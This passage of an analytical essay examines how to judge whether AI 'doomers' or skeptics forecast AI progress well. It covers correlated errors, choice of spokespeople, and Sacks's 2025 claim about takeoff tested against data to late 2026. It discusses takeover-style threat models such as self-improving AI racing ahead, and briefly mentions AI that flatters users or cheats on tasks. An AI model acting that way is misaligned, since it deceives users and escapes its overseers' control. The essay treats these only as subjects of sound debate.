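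To his credit, he reports his misses frankly. But his main conclusion also suits him, because people had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. LEAP provides median forecasts for experts, superforecasters and the public. Nobody runs such a panel of company leaders, so how they score depends on which of their many public statements a scorer picks.

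Todd also cites an AI Impacts survey, answered in December 2024 and published in 2026, of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. The median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians haven't yet formally confirmed the proof, and doing so may take years, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

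The researchers met a clear membership rule and answered before the outcome, so this is fair evidence that most of them expected AI to progress far more slowly in mathematics than it did. But it covers only one subject. *Through a Glass Darkly*, from the magazine Asterisk, checked 352 AI researchers' answers about 32 milestones in a 2016 survey. About six years later, it concluded that overall they had judged progress "just right".

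The choice of questions has changed the verdict on other communities too. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser degree, economic indicators. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose respondents underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%, although FrontierMath is Todd's best example for his title's claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI.

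The scorers in these cases have different connections to the forecasters.

| Forecasters | Scorer | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 2022 tournament | Forecasting Research Institute | Recruited them and chose the questions |
| LEAP panelists, on whether AGI exists | A majority of LEAP panelists | They are the forecasters |
| Experts, superforecasters, company leaders and Todd | Todd | One of the forecasters |
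| AI researchers in the 2016 survey | Asterisk | Did not run the survey |
| People in the archive | Patrick Grady | Chose the entries |

A score can be right even if the scorer has ties to the people being scored. Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, coauthors the Institute's reports, yet the Institute announced that superforecasters had done worse than experts on AI. That result is more believable than the opposite would have been. But an outsider can check a result only if the scorer publishes the list of people, the questions and the grading method.

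In Todd's comparison, superforecasters come out worst and company leaders best, but it contains no test of anyone's estimate of catastrophe.

### Many members, few independent tests

If 50 members of a community make the same mistake after relying on the same argument, that is closer to one failure than to 50.

Suppose each person's error has variance v, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error of n people is then v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent errors would have a variance of v/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as informative:

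m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 50 people whose errors correlate at 0.8, m is 50/(1 + 49 × 0.8) = 50/40.2, or about 1.2. The table compares 50 people with a panel of 339, the size of LEAP.

| Correlation between errors | 50 people count as | 339 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 339 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Adding people soon stops helping, because m can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.8, a million people would count as 1.25.

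A large sample still helps show what a community believes. If a researcher draws people at random, 339 answers give a much better estimate of the community's median than 50, even if everyone took their answer from the same blog post. But 339 answers aren't much better evidence than 50 that the median is right. News reports often treat a survey of thousands of researchers as if each of them had separately investigated when AGI will arrive.

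Nobody has measured r for the communities in the AI dispute, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. Members read the same papers, watch the same benchmarks and trust some of the same people. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both camps, one of the most informative signs about AI risk would be whether their own peers changed their minds. In the tournament, both groups erred in the same direction on all four AI tests. But combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so the participants cannot all have made identical errors on every question. The correlation is probably higher on some subjects than on others.

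A critic who has many resolved forecasts can estimate r by checking how often members miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. A critic who doesn't should calculate the result for several values of r, as with the group mean in partial pooling. The adjustment applies to successes too. If 50 people correctly predicted fast progress because they all extended the same trend line, they deserve credit for trusting it, but a reader learns only that one trend continued.

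A panel would benefit more from including people who think differently than from adding more people. Mixing professions may not be enough, since LEAP's economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists all gave similar forecasts and may all turn out to be wrong.

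## Choosing spokespeople and handling fringe voices

Most public arguments about AI rely on quotes from one or two members of a camp rather than a panel of several hundred people. Writers treat those members as typical of the rest, so their conclusions depend heavily on whom they quote.

### Ninety people at 5% and ten at 99%

Suppose an association of 100 people who study AI risk asks its members how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Ninety say 5% and ten say 99%. The ten make livelier interviews and get half the press coverage. Twenty members are specialists, and five of them said 99%. The elected chair also said 99%.

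| Figure | How a writer gets it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Median of all 100 members | What does a typical member think? |
| 14.4% | Mean of all 100 members | What is the group's forecast if every member has equal weight? |
| 28.5% | Mean of the 20 specialists | What is the forecast if only specialists count, equally? |
| 52% | Mean weighted by press coverage | What would a newspaper reader hear on average? |
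| 99% | The chair's answer | What does the chair think? |

A writer could present any of these as "what people worried about AI believe".

Headcount is the right method for a claim about what members believe, and here the median is exactly what most of them forecast. No member gave a figure close to the mean of 14.4%, and the ten account for 9.9 of those 14.4 points. The mean is more useful to a funder who trusts all 100 people equally and needs a single probability to act on.

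Some members know more than others about whether a catastrophe is likely, so it makes sense to weight their views on that question by expertise. The writer then has to decide who is an expert without looking at their answers, and credentials are an imperfect guide. In the 2022 tournament, experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI tests but less accurate on climate technology.

Weighting by influence suits questions about a movement's effects. A senator who learns about AI risk from the newspapers may vote as if the association had said 52%, whatever its median forecast. But coverage is a poor measure of what members believe, because editors decide whom to quote. In this example, each of the ten gets nine times as much coverage as each of the ninety.

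Formal office matters if the members have agreed that the office holder may speak for them. If an association's rules let the chair announce its forecasts, her forecast of 99% can become the official position even if nine-tenths of the members disagree. Without such a rule, the forecast is only her opinion. Neither AI risk concern nor AI skepticism has a chair who could set an official position for everyone who holds that view.

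A fringe voice is someone who meets a group's stated membership rule but whose forecast is far from those of most members. The ten are fringe voices, and they are also the best-known people in the association. Writers easily miss that combination because they tend to assume that famous members are typical.

### Answering Yudkowsky instead of a movement

Critics of concern about AI risk often choose Yudkowsky as its spokesperson. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) explained why they chose him in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, which aims in the long term to automate all valuable work, and they wanted to answer people who say that their work will destroy the world. They could find no standard argument to answer and no single text that unifies the AI safety community, but they saw Yudkowsky as its central figure. He and Nate Soares had just published *If Anyone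 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the three said "comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom."

The book's central thesis is that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues replied that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and give almost no evidence from existing systems. They also argued that the misbehavior the two men do cite, such as a chatbot praising Hitler, looks more human than alien. They added that Yudkowsky and Soares had foreseen neither language models nor that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly, and had then claimed that their theory fitted the new evidence all along.

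Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the choice of spokesperson. One of them, Tristan, found the case for AI doom fairly convincing but didn't think the book presented it well. He called Yudkowsky and Soares the most prominent proponents of that case but said they are widely regarded as eccentric. In his view, the critics should have read several texts and answered the best version of the argument. He said they had missed, for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which an extremely powerful AI is dangerous if its goals differ at all from what people collectively want. Those goals don't have to be alien, so showing that chatbots misbehave in human ways doesn't refute Bostrom.

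Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, defended the essay, arguing that there was little reason to search the authors' old writings for something better. The book was their latest and most careful statement, and other reviewers had complained that it differed too little from their earlier work. Bouchard also warned that someone who improves an opponent's argument may end up with a view that the opponent would reject. But Bouchard agreed that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares does not refute the views of the AI safety community overall, a concession that is more persuasive because Bouchard called the essay "incredibly strong".

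S.K., who replied to the essay point by point on LessWrong, did not object to the choice of Yudkowsky. When Barnett and colleagues argued that developers can make AI safe by testing and correcting successive versions, S.K. cited *AI 2027*, in which a company does this and still ends up with a dangerous system. Other people wrote that scenario, so even a defender of the book had to go beyond Yudkowsky's writing to answer the criticism.

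Barnett and colleagues have good reasons for answering Yudkowsky. He is influential, many people share his views, and a reply to a real book is easier to check than a reply to an imaginary average member of a movement. But his influence does not show how many people accept his argument. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) identifies at least six serious arguments for working on AI safety, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others. A reply to one argument gives only the people who rely on it a reason to change their minds. Barnett and colleagues regard some risks as plausible, such as AI that flatters users or cheats on tasks, so they are not arguing against people who mainly fear those risks.

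Some critics think the choice of text hardly matters. In *against doom and pause ai*, segyges summarizes an essay by the blogger 1a3orn as saying that people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because of any particular argument. If that is true, no reply to a book will persuade many of them, though some of the arguments could still be correct.

Yudkowsky may also be a fringe voice on the probability of catastrophe. He is close to certain that people will die if someone builds superintelligence under present conditions. Among the eleven "concerned" participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the highest starting estimate was 65%. The comparison is rough, because the participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 without assuming that anyone builds superintelligence, and they were not a random sample of worried people. But it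 is a reason to check whether other worried people share his confidence.

The same caution applies to Barnett. In the comments he said he was one of very few people who have both studied the arguments for AI risk deeply and openly work to speed up AI. If he is right, a critic who refuted him would learn little about other skeptics.

### A typical doomer and a typical skeptic

In March 2026, Marcus wrote that a post by Max Tegmark was "perhaps not representative of all doomers" but typical of what he had heard from many. He was using the post to support two different claims.

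One claim was about influence. Marcus argued that the loudest doomers had oversold AI by announcing that human-level systems were imminent, and that this gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. A claim like this can reasonably focus on famous people, whether or not most people worried about AI agree with them. Marcus would still need evidence that officials were listening to them rather than, for example, to the companies' own salesmen.

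Marcus's other claim was that Tegmark's view is common, and to support that he needed to count how many people hold it. What a person has "heard from many" depends on who talks most and whom the press quotes. Someone who had read 20 quotations from members of the invented association would on average have seen the 99% forecast ten times and could honestly call it typical, though only one member in ten holds it. Marcus himself complained that "doomsday noise" had drowned out calmer predictions. If any of those came from people worried about AI, he should include them when he decides what is typical.

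Fifteen months earlier, the technology journalist Casey Newton had used Marcus in much the same way. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (December 2024), Newton divided the debate into people who think AI is "fake and sucks" and people who think it is "real and dangerous", with Marcus as his main example of a skeptic. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, summarized Newton as arguing that the first camp is immune to evidence and the second is basically right. Marcus objected in *Hard-forked!*, which opens with a line from *Annie Hall* in which a woman says she loves "being reduced to a cultural stereotype." He acknowledged in the subtitle that Newton got some things right.

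Marcus was the best-known representative of the camp that thinks AI is fake, but he was an odd choice. Newton, quoted in Mind Matters (2024), admitted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but said his arguments were useful to people who believe it. Marcus has since written that society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even 10 or 20 years would not be a long time to prepare.

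In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley tried to describe the skeptics more accurately. According to Willison (2024), he proposed at least nine groups in place of Newton's two camps. Riley put Simon Willison, a programmer, among the "Technical AI Skeptics", who try to understand what AI can do and enjoy finding its faults. Willison thought that sounded right. Riley expected some of the people he listed to resist being called skeptics.

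Newton and Marcus each admitted that their example didn't quite fit and then used it anyway. Readers will probably remember the example and forget the qualification. Both could have made their point safely by writing about what one named person said and how much influence that person had.

### Weak men, nutpicking and groups that look alike

Philosophers have a name for choosing a poor opponent. In *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014), Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguish three ways of misrepresenting the other side:

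- a straw man, in which the critic distorts what somebody said;
- a weak man, in which the critic accurately reports a poor argument, refutes it, and draws a conclusion about the whole case or the people who make it;
- a hollow man, in which the critic invents a silly view and attributes it to "some people".

The weak man is the hardest to spot, because every quotation can be correct. Aikin and Casey use the example of someone who recommends local food because it saves fuel, needs less fertilizer and supports nearby farms. A critic shows that it saves hardly any fuel, then calls the whole idea ludicrous without mentioning the other two reasons. Critics in the AI dispute can also do this with people, by quoting the most careless member of a camp word for word and letting readers assume that the rest are no better.

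People call the cruder version "nutpicking", a word coined in 2006 by a commenter on Kevin Drum's political blog. It means searching comment sections for the silliest or most extreme opponent. On a site with thousands of users, somebody has nearly always said something absurd, so finding an example shows almost nothing about the other users.

Aikin and Casey accept that critics can have good reason to answer weak arguments. A bad argument may have many followers, and refuting it can make a better discussion possible. They think doing so becomes a fallacy when the critic uses it to end the discussion too early or to suggest that the opponents are incompetent. By this standard, Barnett and colleagues were entitled to answer a widely read book at length, but they would have committed a fallacy if they had concluded that nobody has a serious argument for worrying about AI.

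They also describe the opposite mistake, the "iron man", in which someone makes an argument stronger than it was. In a 2012 television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and the interviewer correctly pointed out that Reagan had. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency. That claim is easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it, and substituting it made the interviewer look mistaken. Bouchard gave Tristan a similar warning. If defenders replace Yudkowsky's argument with a milder one and attribute it to him, they make his critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

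One reason these tactics work is that people tend to see outsiders as more alike than they are. In a 1980 experiment, the psychologists George Quattrone and Edward Jones had students at Princeton and Rutgers watch a student make a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people, and then estimate how many students at his university would choose the same. Participants generalized more from his choice when they thought he attended the other university, particularly when they had no strong expectation beforehand. The two camps in the AI dispute may behave differently, but worried people may take Marcus as typical of skeptics, and skeptics may take Yudkowsky as typical of worried people, while each side notices the many disagreements within its own ranks.

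### Disowning a member who was wrong

A movement can also use the warning against judging a group by its fringe as an excuse. It might enjoy the attention that a dramatic forecaster brings, then say after his forecast fails that he never spoke for anyone else. If it does this every time, no failed forecast will ever count against it.

If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the members of the invented association have an average Brier score of 0.100. If the association then disowns the ten who said 99%, the average drops to 0.0025, about 40 times better, although nobody's forecast has improved. If the catastrophe does happen, the members' average is 0.81, but the association could point to the ten, who score 0.0001, and say that it had warned everyone.

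A critic can use dates to distinguish honest disagreement from an excuse. Members of a group who publicly rejected a forecast before its deadline can fairly say afterwards that it wasn't theirs. Tristan's remark that people regard Yudkowsky and Soares as eccentric passes this test, because their main forecast hasn't resolved. So does Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 statement that he knew of only two people at Anthropic who shared the company's boldest forecast. Members who first object after a forecast has failed deserve much less credit.

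How the group treated the forecaster is also evidence of whether it endorsed his forecast. An organization that put the forecast in its fundraising letters has adopted it, and cannot dismiss it as his private opinion when it fails. Inviting him to speak at a conference is weaker evidence, since organizers also invite people they disagree with. Silence is weaker still, because most members of any large movement have never commented on most of its famous people, and they may not have noticed the forecast.

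A member who met the membership rule stays on the list even if others in the group rejected him in advance. The others can truthfully say they disagreed with him, but not that nobody in their group made the forecast.

The same rules apply to skeptics. If Ed Zitron is wrong about the AI companies' finances, skeptics who criticized his reasoning beforehand should not share the blame. A skeptic who recommended his newsletter for years should explain what she was recommending. She may have admired his research into company accounts without believing his forecasts, but she should be able to point to something she wrote at the time that made this distinction.

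### Fringe forecasters who turn out to be right

Sometimes the ten are right and the ninety are wrong, and people then give whoever saw it coming a great deal of authority on what happens next. How much authority that person deserves depends partly on how many others were guessing.

Suppose 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that at least one of them does is

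1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 62%

About ten others will typically get nine right. A journalist who interviews the winner will be talking to someone whose perfect record came from luck.

A perfect record can still be good evidence of skill if enough forecasters are skilled. Suppose skilled people get each question right 80% of the time, which gives them about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. If only one of the 1,000 is skilled and the rest toss coins, someone with a perfect record has about a 10% chance of being the skilled one. If 100 are skilled, the chance that a perfect scorer is skilled rises to about 92%. Thousands of people make public forecasts about AI, and nobody knows how many are skilled, so a critic should be cautious about a forecaster who became known only after a success.

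Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They derived this from a formal model, and found that two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal were consistent with it. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this happens because people who overreact to what they see are more likely to predict extreme outcomes, and so to be right when one occurs.

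A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose an outcome varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and anything above 2 counts as extreme. Forecasters see a signal equal to the outcome plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The best forecast is half the signal, because the other half is on average noise. A careful forecaster predicts that, while an excitable one predicts the full signal.

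If the outcome turns out to be 2.5, there is about a 7% chance that the careful forecaster predicted an extreme event, since that requires a signal above 4. The excitable forecaster needs a signal above only 2, so the chance is about 69%. Someone who asks only which of them foresaw this event will probably choose the excitable one. Yet over many forecasts, the excitable forecaster's average squared error is twice the careful forecaster's, and about four in five of his predictions of an extreme event are false alarms.

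The Wall Street Journal data may be a weak test. Daily Speculations, a markets blog, objected that the data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and asked why the researchers had not used a longer or more recent period. Results from three years of economic forecasts could reflect chance. But the argument doesn't depend on those data alone, because it holds whenever forecasters differ in how strongly they react to noisy information.

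Early success can also make later success easier. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said that a firm that got lucky one year starts the next with an advantage. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2023), in *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders*, showed that when past results affect later chances in this way, they also change how much a success reveals about competence. An AI forecaster who becomes famous for one correct prediction may gain access to researchers, unpublished results and a paid staff. Her later forecasts may then be better than other people's mostly because of these resources, rather than the talent people saw in her first one.

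In the AI dispute, an extreme event might be a sudden leap in what AI can do or a collapse in the value of AI companies. When one happens, a critic should check how many other leaps or collapses the successful forecaster had predicted. Someone who has repeatedly forecast faster progress than others, and whose full list of forecasts is mostly correct, has done more than make one lucky guess. After several years of rapid progress, forecasts that once sounded extreme may have been accurate.

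A single correct forecast can be strong evidence if the reader was already following the forecaster. Suppose that before the outcome, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the ten members who forecast 99% understand the subject better than the ninety who forecast 5%. If the event happens, she should raise that to about 69%, because the ten considered the event about 20 times as likely as the ninety did. This calculation doesn't apply if she found the ten only by searching afterwards for anyone who had predicted the event, because she would have found somebody whatever had happened.

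### One rule for both camps

Fringe voices belong in a group's record in proportion to their share of its members, under their own names, and on the same terms whether they turn out right or wrong. A writer describing the invented association would say that 90 of its 100 members gave 5% and ten gave 99%, name the ten, and mention that they received half the press coverage. If the article is about the association's effect on politics, the ten can take up most of it, as long as readers also learn that most members disagreed with them.

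When a movement has no membership list, nobody knows what share of it agrees with a given forecast. The writer can look for a survey that asked a defined group the same question. If there isn't one, she should attribute the forecast to the person who made it and say that she doesn't know how many others agree. She can accurately call Yudkowsky "one of the most influential people worried about AI", but to write "Yudkowsky, and therefore the doomers" she would need a figure for how many of them share his forecast.

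Suppose a survey of 100 skeptics finds that 90 give a 40% chance that AI will do most office work by 2040, and 10 give 1%. If AI does most office work by then, critics shouldn't say that skeptics had called it practically impossible, because only 10 of them had. If it doesn't, the other 90 shouldn't claim credit for the excellent score those 10 earned.

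## Testing the claim that a whole movement was wrong

Anyone who says "the doomers were wrong" or "the skeptics were wrong" is making a claim about what most of a movement predicted, as well as about what happened. To check it, a critic has to count how many people in the movement made the prediction. Two climate scientists and a journalist did a similar count to test a claim about climate science, and their method would work for AI too.

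### Counting climate papers from the 1970s

Some people who doubt global warming say that climate scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was imminent. They argue that because those scientists were wrong, today's scientists may be wrong about warming. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) tested whether scientists in the 1970s had agreed about this.

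They searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR for terms such as "global warming" and "global cooling", then followed up references in the papers they found. They kept papers from 1965 to 1979 that dealt with the climate over the coming decades or century, so they excluded predictions of an ice age several thousand years away.

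They then sorted the papers into warming, cooling and neutral groups. A paper counted as warming if it projected higher temperatures or estimated the warming from something already increasing, such as carbon dioxide. A paper counted as cooling if it projected lower temperatures or estimated the cooling from something already increasing, such as industrial particles. The neutral group held papers that expected no change, discussed both influences without saying which would be stronger, or said that too little was known to make a prediction.

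| | Papers | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

Only about one paper in ten pointed to cooling. Counting all 20 neutral papers as cooling would still leave warming ahead, 44 to 27. Peterson and colleagues also cite a 1977 survey of 24 eminent climatologists, who on the whole expected slight warming.

The count shows which way research pointed, but not how many forecasts failed. Most of the papers didn't predict a temperature for a particular date, and many studied only one influence on the climate. A scientist who showed that industrial particles cool the Earth went into the cooling group, even if he thought carbon dioxide would matter more. By the standards of 2008, only two papers got the direction of the effect they studied wrong, and one of those was a warming paper.

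Citations are also an imperfect measure of support, because scientists cite papers they disagree with. The most cited cooling paper, by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider in 1971, received 144 of the 325 cooling citations, and critics quickly found flaws in it. Counting the 71 papers also counts some people more than once. Schneider wrote or co-wrote that cooling paper and three warming papers from 1974 and 1975.

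Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that a computer search could not exactly reproduce theirs, because they followed up some references by hand. Two of the three were also defending their own field. But they list every paper and the group they put it in, so a reader who suspects bias can sort the papers again.

They also explain how people came to believe that scientists had agreed on cooling. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report as saying that the present warm period "should be drawing to an end" and would lead into the next glacial age. He left out the words "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, which said that people had possibly, or even probably, already put the climate on a different path. *Newsweek*'s much-cited 1975 article on the cooling world quoted four scientists by name, none of whom made a prediction. The *New York Times*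 ran one article that year about possible major cooling and another about a warming trend, so a critic could cite old newspapers in support of either view.

The argument continued after the count, and ten years later *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth* (Kirtley 2018) described the tricks people used to keep the claim alive. But anyone who makes the claim now has to say which of the 71 papers belong in a different group.

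A critic of an AI movement could copy the method by choosing a source, such as every post about takeoff on one forum before 2025, and sorting the posts into groups, including a neutral one. The critic should then publish the list. Choosing a source is harder here than choosing a set of journals, because people who worry about AI have done much of their arguing in blog posts and chat logs.

### What Sacks wrote in August 2025

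On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said these narratives assumed a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. The full text is in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*.

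He gave three reasons for thinking the opposite was happening:

- the leading models had similar scores on benchmarks;
- companies kept overtaking one another with new versions, which he said "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off";
- models were becoming more specialized, with different strengths in areas such as coding and mathematics.

Sacks welcomed this because he thinks the most likely bad outcome of AI is that companies and the state combine their power to censor and control people, which is harder when five American companies are competing.

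Sacks also hedged, writing that "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quoted that line. Near the end he added that there was "no guarantee that this continues". With these caveats, his claim is that the takeoff forecast had not come true by August 2025, which is easier to defend than "wrong" because "wrong" suggests the matter is closed.

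On Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post under a headline without any caveat, but his own comment was more limited. He was pleased with GPT-5, but thought it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios for AI, "whether destructive or utopian". That counts against people who promise utopia as well as people who fear disaster, and Cowen didn't name anyone in either group.

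### Who predicted which kind of takeoff

Sacks put three forecasts into one sentence: that AI will go very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, that it will do so by improving itself, and that a single project will leave the rest behind. People worried about AI have disagreed about these forecasts for years.

Yudkowsky comes closest to holding all three, since in 2008 he described a small team whose AI would rewrite itself and improve explosively. Paul Christiano is the best-known opponent of this picture among people worried about AI. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across many, and argues that the second is more likely. His main reason was that it is easier to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself. He concluded that somebody would build a slightly worse AGI first,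 and that it would already have transformed the world by the time anyone built a real one.

Christiano turned this into a forecast that economists could check. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is "slow" only compared with Yudkowsky's version. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

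Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this directly in 2021 and published the debate as a transcript. Yudkowsky began by typing out his objections to Christiano's essay as he read it. Neither side was as confident as the word "narrative" suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten, even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Kokotajlo and Lifland combined the forecasts differently in *AI 2027*. In their scenario, takeoff is fast and depends on self-improvement, but the leading company starts only three to nine months ahead.

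| Forecast | Who among the worried made it | Who among the worried expected something else | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very fast takeoff | Yudkowsky; Kokotajlo and Lifland | Christiano, though he gave it about one chance in three | Has not happened, but most of the forecasts are still open |
| One project leaves the rest behind | Yudkowsky | Christiano; *AI 2027* began with a small lead | Has not happened |
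| AI improves itself and so drives the takeoff | Yudkowsky; Kokotajlo and Lifland | Christiano expected a broader acceleration | AI apparently speeds up AI research, but people dispute by how much |

People who aren't worried can make these forecasts too. Prakash Narayanan, a popular technology commentator, said on Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that he expects AI to start improving itself within a year. He accepts that part of the takeoff story but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", because he thinks a market with many competitors will stop any one AI from taking control of the future.

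A gradual takeoff also doesn't remove the reason to worry. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the features of a slow takeoff and concludes that it is probably safer on the whole, but not unambiguously so. Its author expects AI to change the economy and society greatly before it becomes superhuman. If so, Sacks's evidence should make a worried person somewhat less worried, but only to the extent that the worry depended on a runaway leader.

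### What had happened by November 2026

Several companies were still close in AI capability. Epoch AI, a research group that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index, measured how long each model had held the top score. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 different models led, typically for about seven weeks each.

This supports Sacks less than it seems to, because Epoch counted models rather than companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described the result as the lead changing hands 17 times, which readers could take to mean that a rival overtook the leader each time. But OpenAI sometimes overtook itself. Its o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and o1 then led for 98 days. OpenAI therefore held the lead for 194 days, while a typical model held it for seven weeks.

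Many of the leads were also tiny. Epoch counts any model with a higher score as the new leader, even if the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. After Epoch revised the index, its table showed GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0.

Sacks described models that are practically tied, so small differences between them don't weaken his argument. The size of the larger gaps is a better test. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it was five points ahead of the model Anthropic had released a week before. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain about 15 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. Anthropic closed nearly all of the gap in less than seven weeks.

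Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compared its newest model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The margins depend heavily on the test. On chart reading, the three scored 73%, 71% and 73% respectively. On an index of remote work, Anthropic's model scored 41% and OpenAI's 21%. On business workflows, Google's scored 54%, Anthropic's 51% and OpenAI's 41%. Anthropic chose the tests and reported the scores, so another company's table might have had a different winner, but even Anthropic's doesn't show one company far ahead of the others overall.

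Models from outside the leading American companies are further behind, but none of the gaps is close to what a takeoff would produce. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 is American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Sacks also expected a major role for open models, which anyone can download and run. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts their average delay at four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025.

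The evidence about self-improvement has changed more since Sacks wrote. According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the research group METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025. METR thought AI itself was probably causing most of the current acceleration. METR is an outside organization, so this is better evidence than a company's description of its own work.

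The companies' own measures are harder to interpret. By Anthropic's count, Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, but that is much less than 80% of its engineers' work. AI progress can also speed up without self-improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the yearly gain on Epoch's index nearly doubled after April 2024. It notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length before answering and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

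Industry leaders still describe full self-improvement as a future development. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. If he is right, the main test of the takeoff forecasts hasn't started.

### Which part of Sacks's claim stands

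Sacks was right that no company had pulled away from the others, and this was still true 15 months later. That counts against anyone who forecast that one would have done so by now. The clearest example is Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast that his own small team would build a transhuman AI, but its last date passed in 2020, so the news from August 2025 was not further evidence against it. Sacks's evidence does count against Yudkowsky's view that a few secret insights would give one group an enormous advantage, because several companies have reached similar results at about the same time.

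The presence of several close rivals in 2025 counts much less against a forecast of what will happen once AI can do research without people. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff at that point can also expect fairly ordinary competition until then. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of seeing several close rivals in 2025 was 60% on the sudden view and 90% on the gradual view. A reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the sudden view 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%. The ratio between the two percentages would have to be far larger for a reader to conclude that the sudden view had been refuted.

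The claim is wrong about Christiano. He expected gradual, widely shared progress seven years before Sacks said this was something "that the Doomers did not expect". He was also still worried in November 2026, when he saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months. His own forecast hasn't come true either, since world output is growing by far less than 19% a year, but he set no date for it.

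Sacks's case is weakest on self-improvement. In August 2025 he could say that models had to be "heavily prompted" and that people had to check their output repeatedly. Anthropic now says that Fable 5.2 works on loosely defined engineering tasks for days, verifies its own work and directs hundreds of other AI agents. A company's description of its own product deserves some doubt, but together with METR's finding it suggests that self-improvement, which the takeoff story requires, is less clearly absent than it was.

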